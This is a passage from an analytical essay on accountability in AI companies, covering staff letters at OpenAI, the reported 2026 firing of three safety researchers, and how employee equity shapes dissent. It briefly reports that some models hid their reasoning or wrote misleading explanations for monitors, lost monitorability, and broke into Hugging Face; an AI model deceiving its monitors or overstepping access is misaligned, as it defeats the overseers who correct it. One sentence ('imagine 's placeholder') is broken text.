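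Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a parliament, a court or a boss. The actor has to explain and justify what they did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing in 2007 about the European Union, but the definition works just as well for a company.

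The definition is deliberately narrow. Neither publishing information nor consulting people in advance meets it, because nobody in particular has to examine published information, and accountability concerns what somebody has already done. The consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose them, and they can be as informal as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

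Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add the further condition that people generally accept both the standards and the forum's right to apply them. Without that, one side is merely coercing the other. Nineteenth-century European powers restrained each other by threatening war but were not accountable to each other. Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which prevent an action by requiring someone else's cooperation. In their view, an American president's veto is a check, and impeachment is a form of accountability.

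Under Bovens's definition, a staff revolt could be a way of holding directors to account, because he counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences for the actor. Grant and Keohane's definition requires that the staff's right to judge the directors be recognised. Nobody had recognised that right at OpenAI in 2023, so under their definition the letter looks more like the threats between the European powers.

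People who argue about employees and accountability often make two different claims, that employees hold executives to account and that employees should themselves answer to somebody. Grant and Keohane describe a similar argument over the World Bank. Its officials complain that the campaign groups criticising it answer to nobody, while the groups complain that the Bank doesn't answer to the poor people its policies affect. Both complaints can be true, and likewise an AI company may not answer to the people its decisions affect while its employees answer to nobody.

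### When executives answer to their staff

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has called pressure from the company's staff "accountability in action". The dispute over Greg Brockman's political donations fits that description fairly well, because both the company and Brockman explained themselves to employees who could quit.

OpenAI's executives chose how much to explain. Employees could keep asking, but they had no way to demand a fuller account, as a parliament can when it summons a minister and punishes a false answer.

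It is also unclear why executives should answer to employees in particular. Grant and Keohane distinguish two views of who may hold the powerful to account, and neither gives employees a special place. On the delegation view, the powerful answer to those who gave them their power, which for a chief executive means the board. On the participation view, they answer to everyone their actions affect, which includes many people besides employees.

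Employees have a special place because of what they can see. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". The three had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them. One of their examples concerned a drop in the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra-class models, meaning how well people can check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had helped look for the cause. An outsider with only the finished product could easily miss such a change, and a director would probably learn of it from someone else's summary.

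William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, thought the main problem was that outsiders didn't know what was happening inside AI companies. He told TIME that the companies were "not really accountable to anyone" because accountability requires that people can share information about wrongdoing. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" boards, regulators and the public about risks.

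Warning others is more modest than vetoing a decision. Bovens gives the example of an ombudsman, who investigates and publishes but usually has to leave it to parliament to force an agency to change. Similarly, a researcher who tells the board that a model has become harder to monitor supplies the facts, and someone with formal authority decides what to do about them. This is the easiest version of Kwon's claim to defend, because it doesn't require employees to have a right to judge their executives, only to know something that the people with that right don't.

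Managers also affect what employees can see. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff judged the directors without knowing that Mira Murati had complained to the board about Sam Altman.

### Holding the signatories to account

Bovens's definition is harder to satisfy when the employees are the ones who should answer. It requires an actor, and a letter with 747 signatures has too many, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum could hold any one signatory responsible for the whole result, but Bovens thinks this is hard to reconcile with modern ideas of fairness, because people contribute to a decision in very different degrees. Murati, who campaigned for the letter, did far more than somebody who only signed it. Judging each person by their own contribution would be fairer, but hardly any signature changed the result by itself, so few signatories would have much to answer for.

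OpenAI's board was the obvious body to hold the signatories to account, but they had forced most of its directors out. The new board published findings from its review, but these were about Altman and the old directors, not the employees who had overruled those directors.

The signatories also did not have to account for themselves to anyone. Employees owe their employer ordinary duties, such as keeping its secrets, but no fiduciary duty like a director's governs when they may threaten to leave. An employee can therefore sign to protect a share sale or to please a manager without breaking any rule.

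Employees who change a decision do not have to give reasons, and those who do can choose which ones to give. OpenAI's staff wrote about the board's conduct but did not say whether Altman had misled the board. If they had been accountable in Bovens's sense, they would have had to address that question too.

It is also hard to question employees who act through a letter. Murati and Ilya Sutskever eventually had to answer some questions under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A court is an excellent forum for this because it can compel testimony, but this one heard from them more than two years later, in a case about something else. Most of the signatories have presumably never had to explain themselves to anybody.

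Anyone can judge a staff letter, but there is no agreed standard for doing so. Bovens describes how professional bodies write codes of practice for doctors or engineers and enforce them through tribunals. AI research has no body that can bar researchers from practising if they threaten to quit for a bad reason.

The remaining way to hold employees accountable is to punish them. A company can fire a few protesters, as Google did in 2024, and a group of fifty will usually fail to change its decision. Seven hundred employees can change it, but a company can't fire 97% of its staff for threatening to leave, because it would lose the people it is trying to keep. Employees therefore become less accountable as they become more powerful.

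Grant and Keohane offer a broader list of seven accountability mechanisms. They wanted ways to restrain states, companies and international organisations when there is no global electorate, so their list doesn't depend on elections.

| Mechanism | Who usually holds others to account | What it could do to employees who change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Managers can dismiss a few people, but not most of the staff |
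| Supervisory | One organisation overseeing another | Little, because no outside organisation oversees a workforce |
| Fiscal | Funders | Investors can withhold money, which also hurts staff who did not sign |
| Legal | Courts | Courts can act on leaks and broken contracts, but resigning is usually lawful |
| Market | Investors and customers | Customers can leave, and other employers can refuse to hire the signatories |
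| Peer | Similar organisations | Other researchers can criticise them or stop working with them |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Named signatories can lose people's respect |

The job market protects AI researchers rather than disciplining them, because other companies compete to hire those who leave, as Microsoft and Salesforce did in November 2023. A large group of signatories probably has nothing worse to fear than criticism from peers and damage to their reputations.

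### Whether personal risk is a substitute

Employees can reply that they risk their jobs, careers and reputations, and that an open letter is public by definition. The risks are real. Like many people leaving OpenAI, Saunders had signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his shares, and he told TIME that the interview might cost him equity "worth millions of dollars". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign one, and believed he was giving up millions by doing so. OpenAI later said it would not take back equity from former employees who criticised it.

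Risks of this size discourage frivolous objections, but employees face them whether or not their objections are sound. Accurate warnings and false alarms both annoy managers, who may be the people whose conduct is in question. Risking punishment by an interested party is different from answering to a forum that weighs the evidence.

The risk also shrinks as a campaign grows, as it did for the last few hundred people to sign at OpenAI.

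The point about openness is better, but Bovens distinguishes publishing something from explaining it to a forum. Readers of an open letter can check its claims and criticise its authors, which nobody can do with a private threat, but they cannot make the authors reply. The "right to warn" signatories seem to have understood this, since they asked for a process for employees to take concerns to board members, regulators and watchdog groups, all of whom could ask follow-up questions.

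### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to audit the incident. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" statement made popular. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026).

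OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that the company also referred to a pattern of misconduct but did not say what any of them had done.

The three replied in the letter quoted earlier. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, and made it public on 8 October. They also posted individual accounts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes what Korbak and Wang say the company told them.

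Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The company told him verbally, never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. In the letter, the three added that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

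Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages and her own arrived in one inbox that did not show whom each was for. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

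Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. The three fired researchers wrote that he did so in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

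The three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site. On 1 September, it had published an article about a technique behind the Astra model that raised security concerns. They wrote that they did not know who the source was and that the article had undermined their own work on limiting such techniques. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

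On 9 October, OpenAI answered that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also denied abandoning its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

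Outsiders can't easily tell whom to believe. The three have good reason to present themselves well, but much of what they say is specific enough to check. For example, OpenAI would have a record of Wang's requests to IT, and board members would know whether they had talked to Balesni. OpenAI has published no such evidence, though companies often keep quiet about individual dismissals for legal reasons. The remark about policies being developed in real time makes an honest mistake more likely, but it also makes it more likely that Korbak crossed a line OpenAI thought it had drawn.

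The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors, despite Altman's public promise on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. OpenAI has so far continued working with METR, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its systems from inside the company, although it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

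### When discipline silences people

None of the three had threatened to resign over a decision, so this was not a dispute over a veto. It does show how a company might hold employees to account.

There is a good case for letting a company fire an employee who shares its secrets with outsiders. When the "right to warn" letter came out in 2024, Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues knowing that "we will keep their confidences". If product teams expect safety researchers to pass on whatever they hear, the teams will stop confiding in them, and the researchers will see fewer of the risks they are there to find. A researcher who decides alone which secrets to share is also exercising a power that nobody granted. Firing the researcher could be a reasonable way to hold them accountable for that.

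Whether a dismissal is reasonable depends on how the company handles it. The employee must have been able to know the rule. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. The employee must also hear the charge and have a chance to answer it, which the three say did not happen with the memo. The company should also judge each person separately. An unwanted inbox, conversations with an auditor and negotiations with other companies have little in common, yet OpenAI explained all three dismissals in the same few sentences.

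Another test is whether the company would have treated someone with different opinions the same way. If a salesperson who opened the same email would also have lost their job, Wang's views on safety had nothing to do with it. If the salesperson would have got a reminder about passwords, Wang's views probably played a part. Only OpenAI has the records to answer this.

Judging by the public information, the dismissals were poor accountability, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The company removed people abruptly for a breach of trust it did not describe, and its own staff had condemned the board for doing nearly the same thing to Altman.

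Bovens points out that people who expect to be judged adjust their behaviour in advance, which is one of the main benefits of accountability. This works well if they know the standard, but otherwise they avoid anything that might come close to breaking it. The dismissed employees wrote that everyone at OpenAI was now "left guessing where the line is". A researcher who cannot tell which conversations with METR are allowed will probably have fewer of them, including the allowed ones. That could happen even if OpenAI only wanted to protect its secrets.

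Wang put it more strongly, warning the remaining staff that if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next, without being told why". The number of staff who fear this is unknown. The evidence of a chilling effect comes mainly from three people describing their former colleagues. OpenAI could reduce the danger with little effort by doing what the three asked and writing down how employees may work with outside organisations.

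### Anonymous dissent

Fear of dismissal is the main reason for signing anonymously, as many signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" did. The organisers checked that these signatories were real employees, but readers could not tell whether a given signatory researched weapons or worked in advertising, had a financial interest in the outcome, or had taken the opposite position a year earlier. Nobody could question them, and their reputations would not suffer if they were wrong.

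How much anonymity matters depends on what the employee is doing. If someone reports anonymously that a safety test never took place, a director or journalist can look for the test and judge the claim by what they find. An anonymous threat to leave puts pressure on the company without giving anyone anything to check, so it deserves more suspicion. It is also less effective, since executives can reasonably doubt that people who won't give their names will quit.

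Anonymity can also shift risk onto other people. Whoever talked to The Information about Astra has stayed anonymous, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni have had to publicly deny being the source. OpenAI has not said that the leak was connected to their dismissal, but a company that cannot find a leaker is likely to look hardest at employees who have spoken openly about the same subject.

### The complaint from Washington

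Some American officials object to researchers' influence because it makes companies harder to deal with. Sources told Curi that policymakers are frustrated when AI companies switch between opposing and supporting the same regulation. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer acting as a leader on policy. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

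OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company has a lot of internal debate, "and that's a good thing", but that this debate does not ultimately drive its policy positions. A White House official contradicted the complaint, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and citing a voluntary safety accord that the company had just signed with the president.

The complaint is weak evidence because it rests on unnamed sources, at least one official disagrees, and a government that wants fewer restrictions on its use of AI benefits when companies' staff don't interfere. A company that changes its mind after a summer of safety incidents may also be learning from them. But the underlying problem is real, because an executive who negotiates with the government has to make promises, and the government can rely on them less if staff can undo them a week later. Bovens calls a related difficulty the problem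 of many eyes, in which an organisation answers to several forums that each apply a different standard. For example, a contract that satisfies the Pentagon may be unacceptable to the researchers who would have to work on it.

Officials could make a more serious complaint, that the person answering their questions did not control the decision. When a legislature wants to know why an organisation did something, it usually calls the person at the top, who takes responsibility for everyone below. Bovens describes this as the normal arrangement in most public organisations, and Congress treats companies in much the same way. The arrangement makes sense as long as the person at the top controls the decisions. If researchers had forced a company to change its position, its chief executive would have to defend a choice that other people had made, and those people could avoid questioning.

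## How equity and loyalty to leaders affect what employees press for

If nobody can question employees after they change a decision, their motives matter a great deal. Most employees of AI companies own part of the company, and many joined to work for a particular leader or with particular colleagues. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had reasons to sign the letter out of money, loyalty and sincere concern for the mission, so we can't tell from that case which mattered most. Research on other industries and the events of 2026 help a little in separating these motives.

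### Amoral drift

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time, and called this "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title and starting point from their argument.

Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders would give up some profit to avoid doing harm, but only to the extent that they feel responsible for it. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and make more money by running it "dirty", for example by polluting a river. Each shareholder weighs the price, the damage, and how likely their own decision is to decide the outcome. In a company with many thousands of shareholders, that likelihood is close to zero.

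For example, imagine 's placeholder

Directors can anticipate this, so they run the company dirty themselves to keep the share price high and deter bidders. Even without a bidder, many directors believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. Hart and Zingales suggest remedies that all take power from ordinary shareholders. A founder can write a commitment to operate cleanly into the company's charter, issue shares with unequal voting rights, or create an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's.

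### How employees became superstakeholders

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted remedies of this kind. The chapter's argument is that they guarded against the wrong people:

1. The founders feared that investors would put profit before safety, so they gave investors little power over the board.
2. The companies needed scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing, which they couldn't afford to pay for entirely in cash. Banks rarely lend to startups.
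3. They therefore paid partly in stakes in their future profits.
4. The people who received these stakes now wanted profit as much as any shareholder, and they had more leverage, because the company couldn't operate without them.
5. The governance structure did nothing to restrain them, because the founders had designed it to restrain shareholders.

The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". Microsoft was also one, because it both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

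Equity also changes how much risk an employee wants the company to take. Someone paid only a salary gains little if the company does very well and loses their job if it fails, so they have reason to prefer stability. A large enough share of the profits can make the risk worthwhile. In most industries, employees also have reason to resist the pursuit of profit, because companies can raise profits by holding down wages or cutting jobs, but AI researchers have had little reason to fear either.

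The chapter adds that OpenAI's directors may have been too insulated to realise how employees would react to Altman's dismissal in November 2023. They had no shareholders, no duty to raise profits and little contact with the staff's daily work. The chapter presents this account as speculation.

The fourth step is the most open to question. Owning shares gives employees a reason to want profit, but that may not be why they sign a letter. Hart and Zingales's shareholder gets the $500 by selling, whereas an OpenAI employee's shares would recover if Altman returned, whether or not that employee had signed. Each of the 747 signatories had only a tiny chance of changing the outcome, so the financial gain from signing was as negligible as the responsibility for the result. The remaining reasons to sign don't depend on the outcome, such as colleagues' approval, good standing with a chief executive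 who might come back, and the satisfaction of speaking one's mind. In a very large letter, social pressure could therefore matter more than the share price, even to people who own a lot of shares.

Hart and Zingales's reasoning applies better to the choice of where to work. A researcher who joins the least careful company receives the whole pay package but, as one extra hire, barely changes what the company does. The chapter warns that people who doubt the dangers of AI may choose "dirty" companies that pay more and have fewer rules. People who believe in the dangers could easily do the same, reasoning that somebody else would have taken the job.

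The few researchers whom a company can't replace might each be able to settle a decision by threatening to leave, so by Hart and Zingales's account they should feel more responsible for the result than their colleagues do. They are also likely to have more money at stake.

### What the shares are worth

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. Investors began pulling out of deals to buy those shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The employees' sale went ahead after Altman returned. In February 2024, OpenAI closed a deal that let them sell shares to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year.

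The chapter describes this as a rise of nearly 300% in the value of employees' equity, but an increase from $29 billion to $80 billion is a rise of 176%. Ignoring any new shares the company issued in between, a holding worth $1 million at the old valuation was worth about $2.8 million at the new one. For a few days in November 2023, employees with equity had reason to fear that it would become worthless.

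Much larger tender offers have followed. These are arranged sales that let employees of a private company turn shares into cash. According to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026, they sold about $7 billion more at a valuation of $852 billion, over 29 times the 2023 valuation. Rahmoune (2026) reported the same deal in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*. This time OpenAI bought the shares itself, whereas it had previously brought in investors such as Thrive and SoftBank. It had filed confidentially in June to go public, according to 李, in *IPO前再套现*.

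Anthropic's employees seem to have been less eager to sell. Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares in early 2026, but employees sold less, perhaps because some expected a better price once the company went public. Even so, staff at the two companies had cashed out about $14 billion by June, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft filing to go public, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and closed just above $97, up 17% from the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above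 IPO price*).

Anthropic's prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares underlying outstanding options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and another 1.03 billion in restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied these by the offer price to get $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives almost the same total.

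That average overstates what a typical employee has. It doesn't subtract tax or the price employees pay to exercise their options, although that price averages $2.91 a share and would reduce the total by only about $5 billion. More importantly, the equity is very unevenly spread. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites outside estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, up to 2,800 had holdings worth more than $10 million, and 600 early employees had more than $100 million. If so, those 600 people own at least $60 billion between them, over a quarter of the total.

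Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*. An employee with $10 million in shares could take out $1 million, while the value of the other $9 million still depended on the market. Anthropic's founders keep voting control, so a bidder like the one Hart and Zingales imagined could not take over the company just by buying shares from other shareholders. But employees can now check the share price every day to see how much investors think a safety decision has cost them.

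### What a safety delay could cost one employee

In a hypothetical example, an employee owns $3 million in shares, and the company is deciding whether to delay a new model for more safety tests. Releasing it on time carries a 5% chance that the shares will lose 60% of their value. Delaying raises that chance to 30%, because a rival may take the company's customers.

- Loss if the shares fall: 60% of $3 million = $1.8 million
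- Expected loss without the delay: 5% of $1.8 million = $90,000
- Expected loss with the delay: 30% of $1.8 million = $540,000
- Expected cost of the delay to the employee: $540,000 − $90,000 = $450,000

An employee can know all this and still support the delay. If they think it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, they are in effect paying $225,000 per point, which many people would consider cheap. A subtler danger is that the $450,000 could also affect what they believe. It gives them a reason to look hard for flaws in the case for delay and to be less critical of the case for release. They may become sincerely convinced that the tests are unnecessary, and neither they nor anyone else could tell how much the money influenced them.

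The result also depends heavily on the probabilities. If going ahead without the tests carried a 40% chance of an accident that cut the share price by 60%, the delay, at 30%, would save the employee an expected $180,000. Shareholding employees have good financial reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company, but much less to worry about harm that falls on other people or that happens after they have sold.

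Employees' appetite for risk also depends on the kind of equity they hold. The chapter says equity gives employees an appetite for risk, which is true of a newly granted option. A recruit with an option to buy shares at $83, when the price is $83, gains from any rise and loses no money if the price falls. Most of the options at Anthropic have much lower exercise prices. At the average exercise price of $2.91, an option was worth about $80 on paper at the offer price, and a 60% fall in the share price would cut that to about $30. Long-serving employees with options like these have large paper gains to protect, so they have less reason to gamble than a recruit.

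The chapter considers changing these incentives by giving employees more shares after, say, three years if the company has met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But somebody has to judge whether it met them, and a board that had already drifted from its commitment to safety could be too lenient. According to the chapter, an outside referee like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be more trustworthy. A harder problem is that some dangers may not appear until decades after a researcher's shares vest, and few people would take a job that made them wait that long to be paid.

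A company could also avoid creating superstakeholders by paying people in cash. It could borrow the money from socially minded lenders, on terms that get worse for its owners if it abandons its mission. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders, and the sums needed have grown since it was written. Replacing Anthropic's employee equity with cash would take well over twice what the company raised in the largest IPO in history.

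### Evidence from corporate fraud

In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) tested whether equity keeps employees quiet about accounting fraud. They compared companies accused of misreporting their finances with similar companies that were not. The accused companies granted ordinary employees more stock options during the years of misreporting than the comparison companies did, and more than they granted afterwards. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations.

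This pattern fits the idea that options keep employees quiet, whether or not executives intended it. But the options weren't assigned at random. A fast-growing company with a soaring share price may be both generous with options and tempted to exaggerate its profits. The study is also about fraud, where an employee who speaks up reveals that the company broke the law. A researcher who wants a model delayed is usually disputing a lawful decision, so colleagues can disagree with them in good faith.

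In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. This supports the claim that insiders notice things auditors and regulators miss.

They also found that rewards matter. In health care, where a whistleblower can often collect part of what the government recovers from the company, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not account for the whole gap.

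Money can evidently encourage people to speak up as well as discourage them. Researchers at AI companies mostly have financial reasons to stay quiet. They own shares that may fall if they win an argument for caution, and they aren't paid in proportion to the harm they prevent.

### Loyalty without money

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that loyal members of an organisation are slower to leave it and more likely to complain in the hope of improving it. Their demands depend on whom or what they are loyal to. Employees loyal to a mission may oppose a chief executive who neglects it, but if their loyalty is to the chief executive, they may oppose a board that is trying to protect the mission.

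Some of this loyalty comes from hiring. People who distrust a company's leader tend not to apply, and those who come to distrust the leader later tend to leave. By 2023, some of the people with the strongest doubts about OpenAI's direction had already left to found Anthropic, which attracts people who trust its own founders. This sorting can produce near-unanimous support for a leader without any pressure on employees. Even if every signature on a letter of support is sincere, the total can be weak evidence of whether the leader deserves it, because the people who would have disagreed work somewhere else.

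Peer pressure affects those who remain, as it probably affected some of the last people to sign the OpenAI letter. But it doesn't always push employees to support the leader or protect the share price. On a team whose senior members talk openly about human extinction, an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated may keep quiet or sign a warning they only half believe.

Fear of retaliation also affects what employees press for, and it has a solid basis in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that in 82% of the fraud cases where they could name the employee who revealed the fraud, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October 2026, whatever the reason, will have reminded their colleagues of the risk.

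When employees' financial interests and their loyalty to a leader favor the same outcome, it is hard to tell which motivates them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff demanded that Altman return as chief executive. Loyalty could explain why they insisted on him rather than accepting anyone who could restore the share price. Financial interest could also explain it, because investors wanted Altman too, so his return was probably the quickest way to restore the price.

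A better test would be whether staff support a leader who asks them to accept a loss. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training for a new model to improve its security, without any public sign of a staff revolt. Employees may have been loyal to the founders, but they may just as easily have agreed with the decision, and a short delay may cost shareholders very little. The opposite test is whether employees will oppose a leader when their shares also give them a reason to stay quiet. That situation arose at OpenAI in 2026.

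### Employees who act against their own shares

The OpenAI employees who donated to Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC set up partly to counter Brockman's political donations, were opposing their own company's president. They were also supporting candidates who want tighter rules for companies like OpenAI, whose shares they own. If those rules reduced OpenAI's profits, the donors would lose money on their shares in addition to what they gave.

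One of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance and another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores, according to Fearn. Bores had co-authored New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers, and was running for Congress. Including smaller gifts to three candidates, Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000, close to the loss in the illustration above. Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable.

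Other OpenAI employees did the same on a smaller scale. People who listed the company as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates. The money had limited effect. Bores narrowly lost, even though groups favouring regulation spent more than twice as much on the race as Leading the Future, the super PAC Brockman funds. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of what Leading the Future had.

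Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, saw the donations as a sign that people at OpenAI were not afraid to disagree with their bosses in public, or even to work against them. The donations show that employees can act against their financial interest, and they are some evidence against the idea that loyalty or fear stops everyone from speaking out. But they don't show that many employees do this, because seven donors to Guardrails Alliance are fewer than one in a thousand of OpenAI's employees, and those whose jobs are public knowledge include several who work on safety.

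*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026) suggests that more employees have similar doubts. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest models can be released safely. Internal tests had shown that the models were difficult or impossible to control, and some models appeared to hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

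The superstakeholder argument doesn't predict this. A company earns much less from models it keeps internal than from models it can sell, and a halt to training would hurt the share price more than almost anything else employees could ask for. The report came out five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its staff had more wealth at stake than ever. Employees at the leading companies were also hardly blinded by loyalty to their leaders. They said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

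Still, the sources described their fears anonymously and did not sign a demand or threaten to resign. Talking to a reporter risks a job, but it doesn't by itself cost anyone $450,000. The two dozen people who chose to talk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The report is good evidence that equity hasn't stopped employees from worrying, but it provides little evidence of what they would give up.

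In response to the concerns, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

### Whether wealth makes dissent cheaper

Equity might eventually make employees more independent. If a company's shares fall by 60%, an employee whose only savings are $3 million in shares loses 60% of their wealth, while one who also has $12 million in the bank loses 12%. Both lose $1.8 million, but only the first may have to change how they live. Wealthy employees can also afford to be fired, sue their employer or go without pay while they campaign. Wealth also made it possible for Cerón Uribe to give away $428,000.

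If the employee in the illustration sells two-thirds of the $3 million holding, the expected cost of the safety delay to that employee falls from $450,000 to $150,000. By this reasoning, every tender offer should make a workforce a little less protective of the share price.

Going public should also make employees less dependent on managers. While a company is private, its managers largely decide when employees can sell their shares, which gives employees a reason to stay on good terms with them. Once employees can sell on a stock exchange, they no longer need the company to find them a buyer. Anthropic's staff have only part of this freedom, because most of their shares were still locked up after the first day of trading.

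Wealth may not produce many dissenters. Unvested shares still tie people to the company, and only a few will give them up as Coxon did. Employees who expect the price to keep rising may not sell, as some at Anthropic apparently did not in early 2026, and so remain as exposed to the share price as before. Those who do become financially independent may retire or start a company. Somebody with $20 million who thinks their employer is reckless can leave without a fight, and their colleagues then lose the person with the most financial freedom to challenge the company's leaders.

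No public data show whether employees who have sold shares dissent more than those who haven't. A company that runs tender offers could find out from its records, but it has little reason to publish the answer.

### A workforce has more than one interest

Reports about what AI company employees want often draw on researchers, especially safety researchers, but the companies also employ salespeople, recruiters, lawyers and accountants. When a company delays a product, a salesperson on commission loses income as well as share value, while a safety researcher may gain time and influence. A new hire whose shares haven't vested also has different interests from one of the 600 early employees with more than $100 million.

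These differences affect which demands almost all employees can support. In November 2023, OpenAI's salespeople and safety researchers could sign the same letter because the company's collapse would have hurt them all, whatever they thought about AI. A demand to stop training would divide them. Only a small share of the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development, even though it asked no company to slow down at that point.

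Two cases can't establish a rule, and OpenAI's staff in 2023 had the unusual advantage of a job offer for everyone. But a revolt by a whole workforce is probably much easier to organise when it protects the company's value than when it reduces it. Employees who want caution that costs the company money will usually have to rely on a small group whom the company can't replace, and hope that their colleagues don't organise against them. Outsiders judging a staff letter would therefore learn more from the signatories' jobs and shareholdings than from the percentage of staff who signed.

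## Employees compared with boards, nonprofit control and regulators

Employees' shares and loyalties make them an unreliable safety check, but they may still be worth having if the alternatives have gaps that employees can fill. Boards, mission bodies, regulators and outside evaluators can also come between an AI company and a dangerous decision. Six criteria help in comparing them:

1. **Independence from profit.** The people deciding lose nothing personally if the company earns less.
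2. **Access to information.** They can find out what the company knows without relying on the executives they are checking.
3. **Competence.** They understand what they find.
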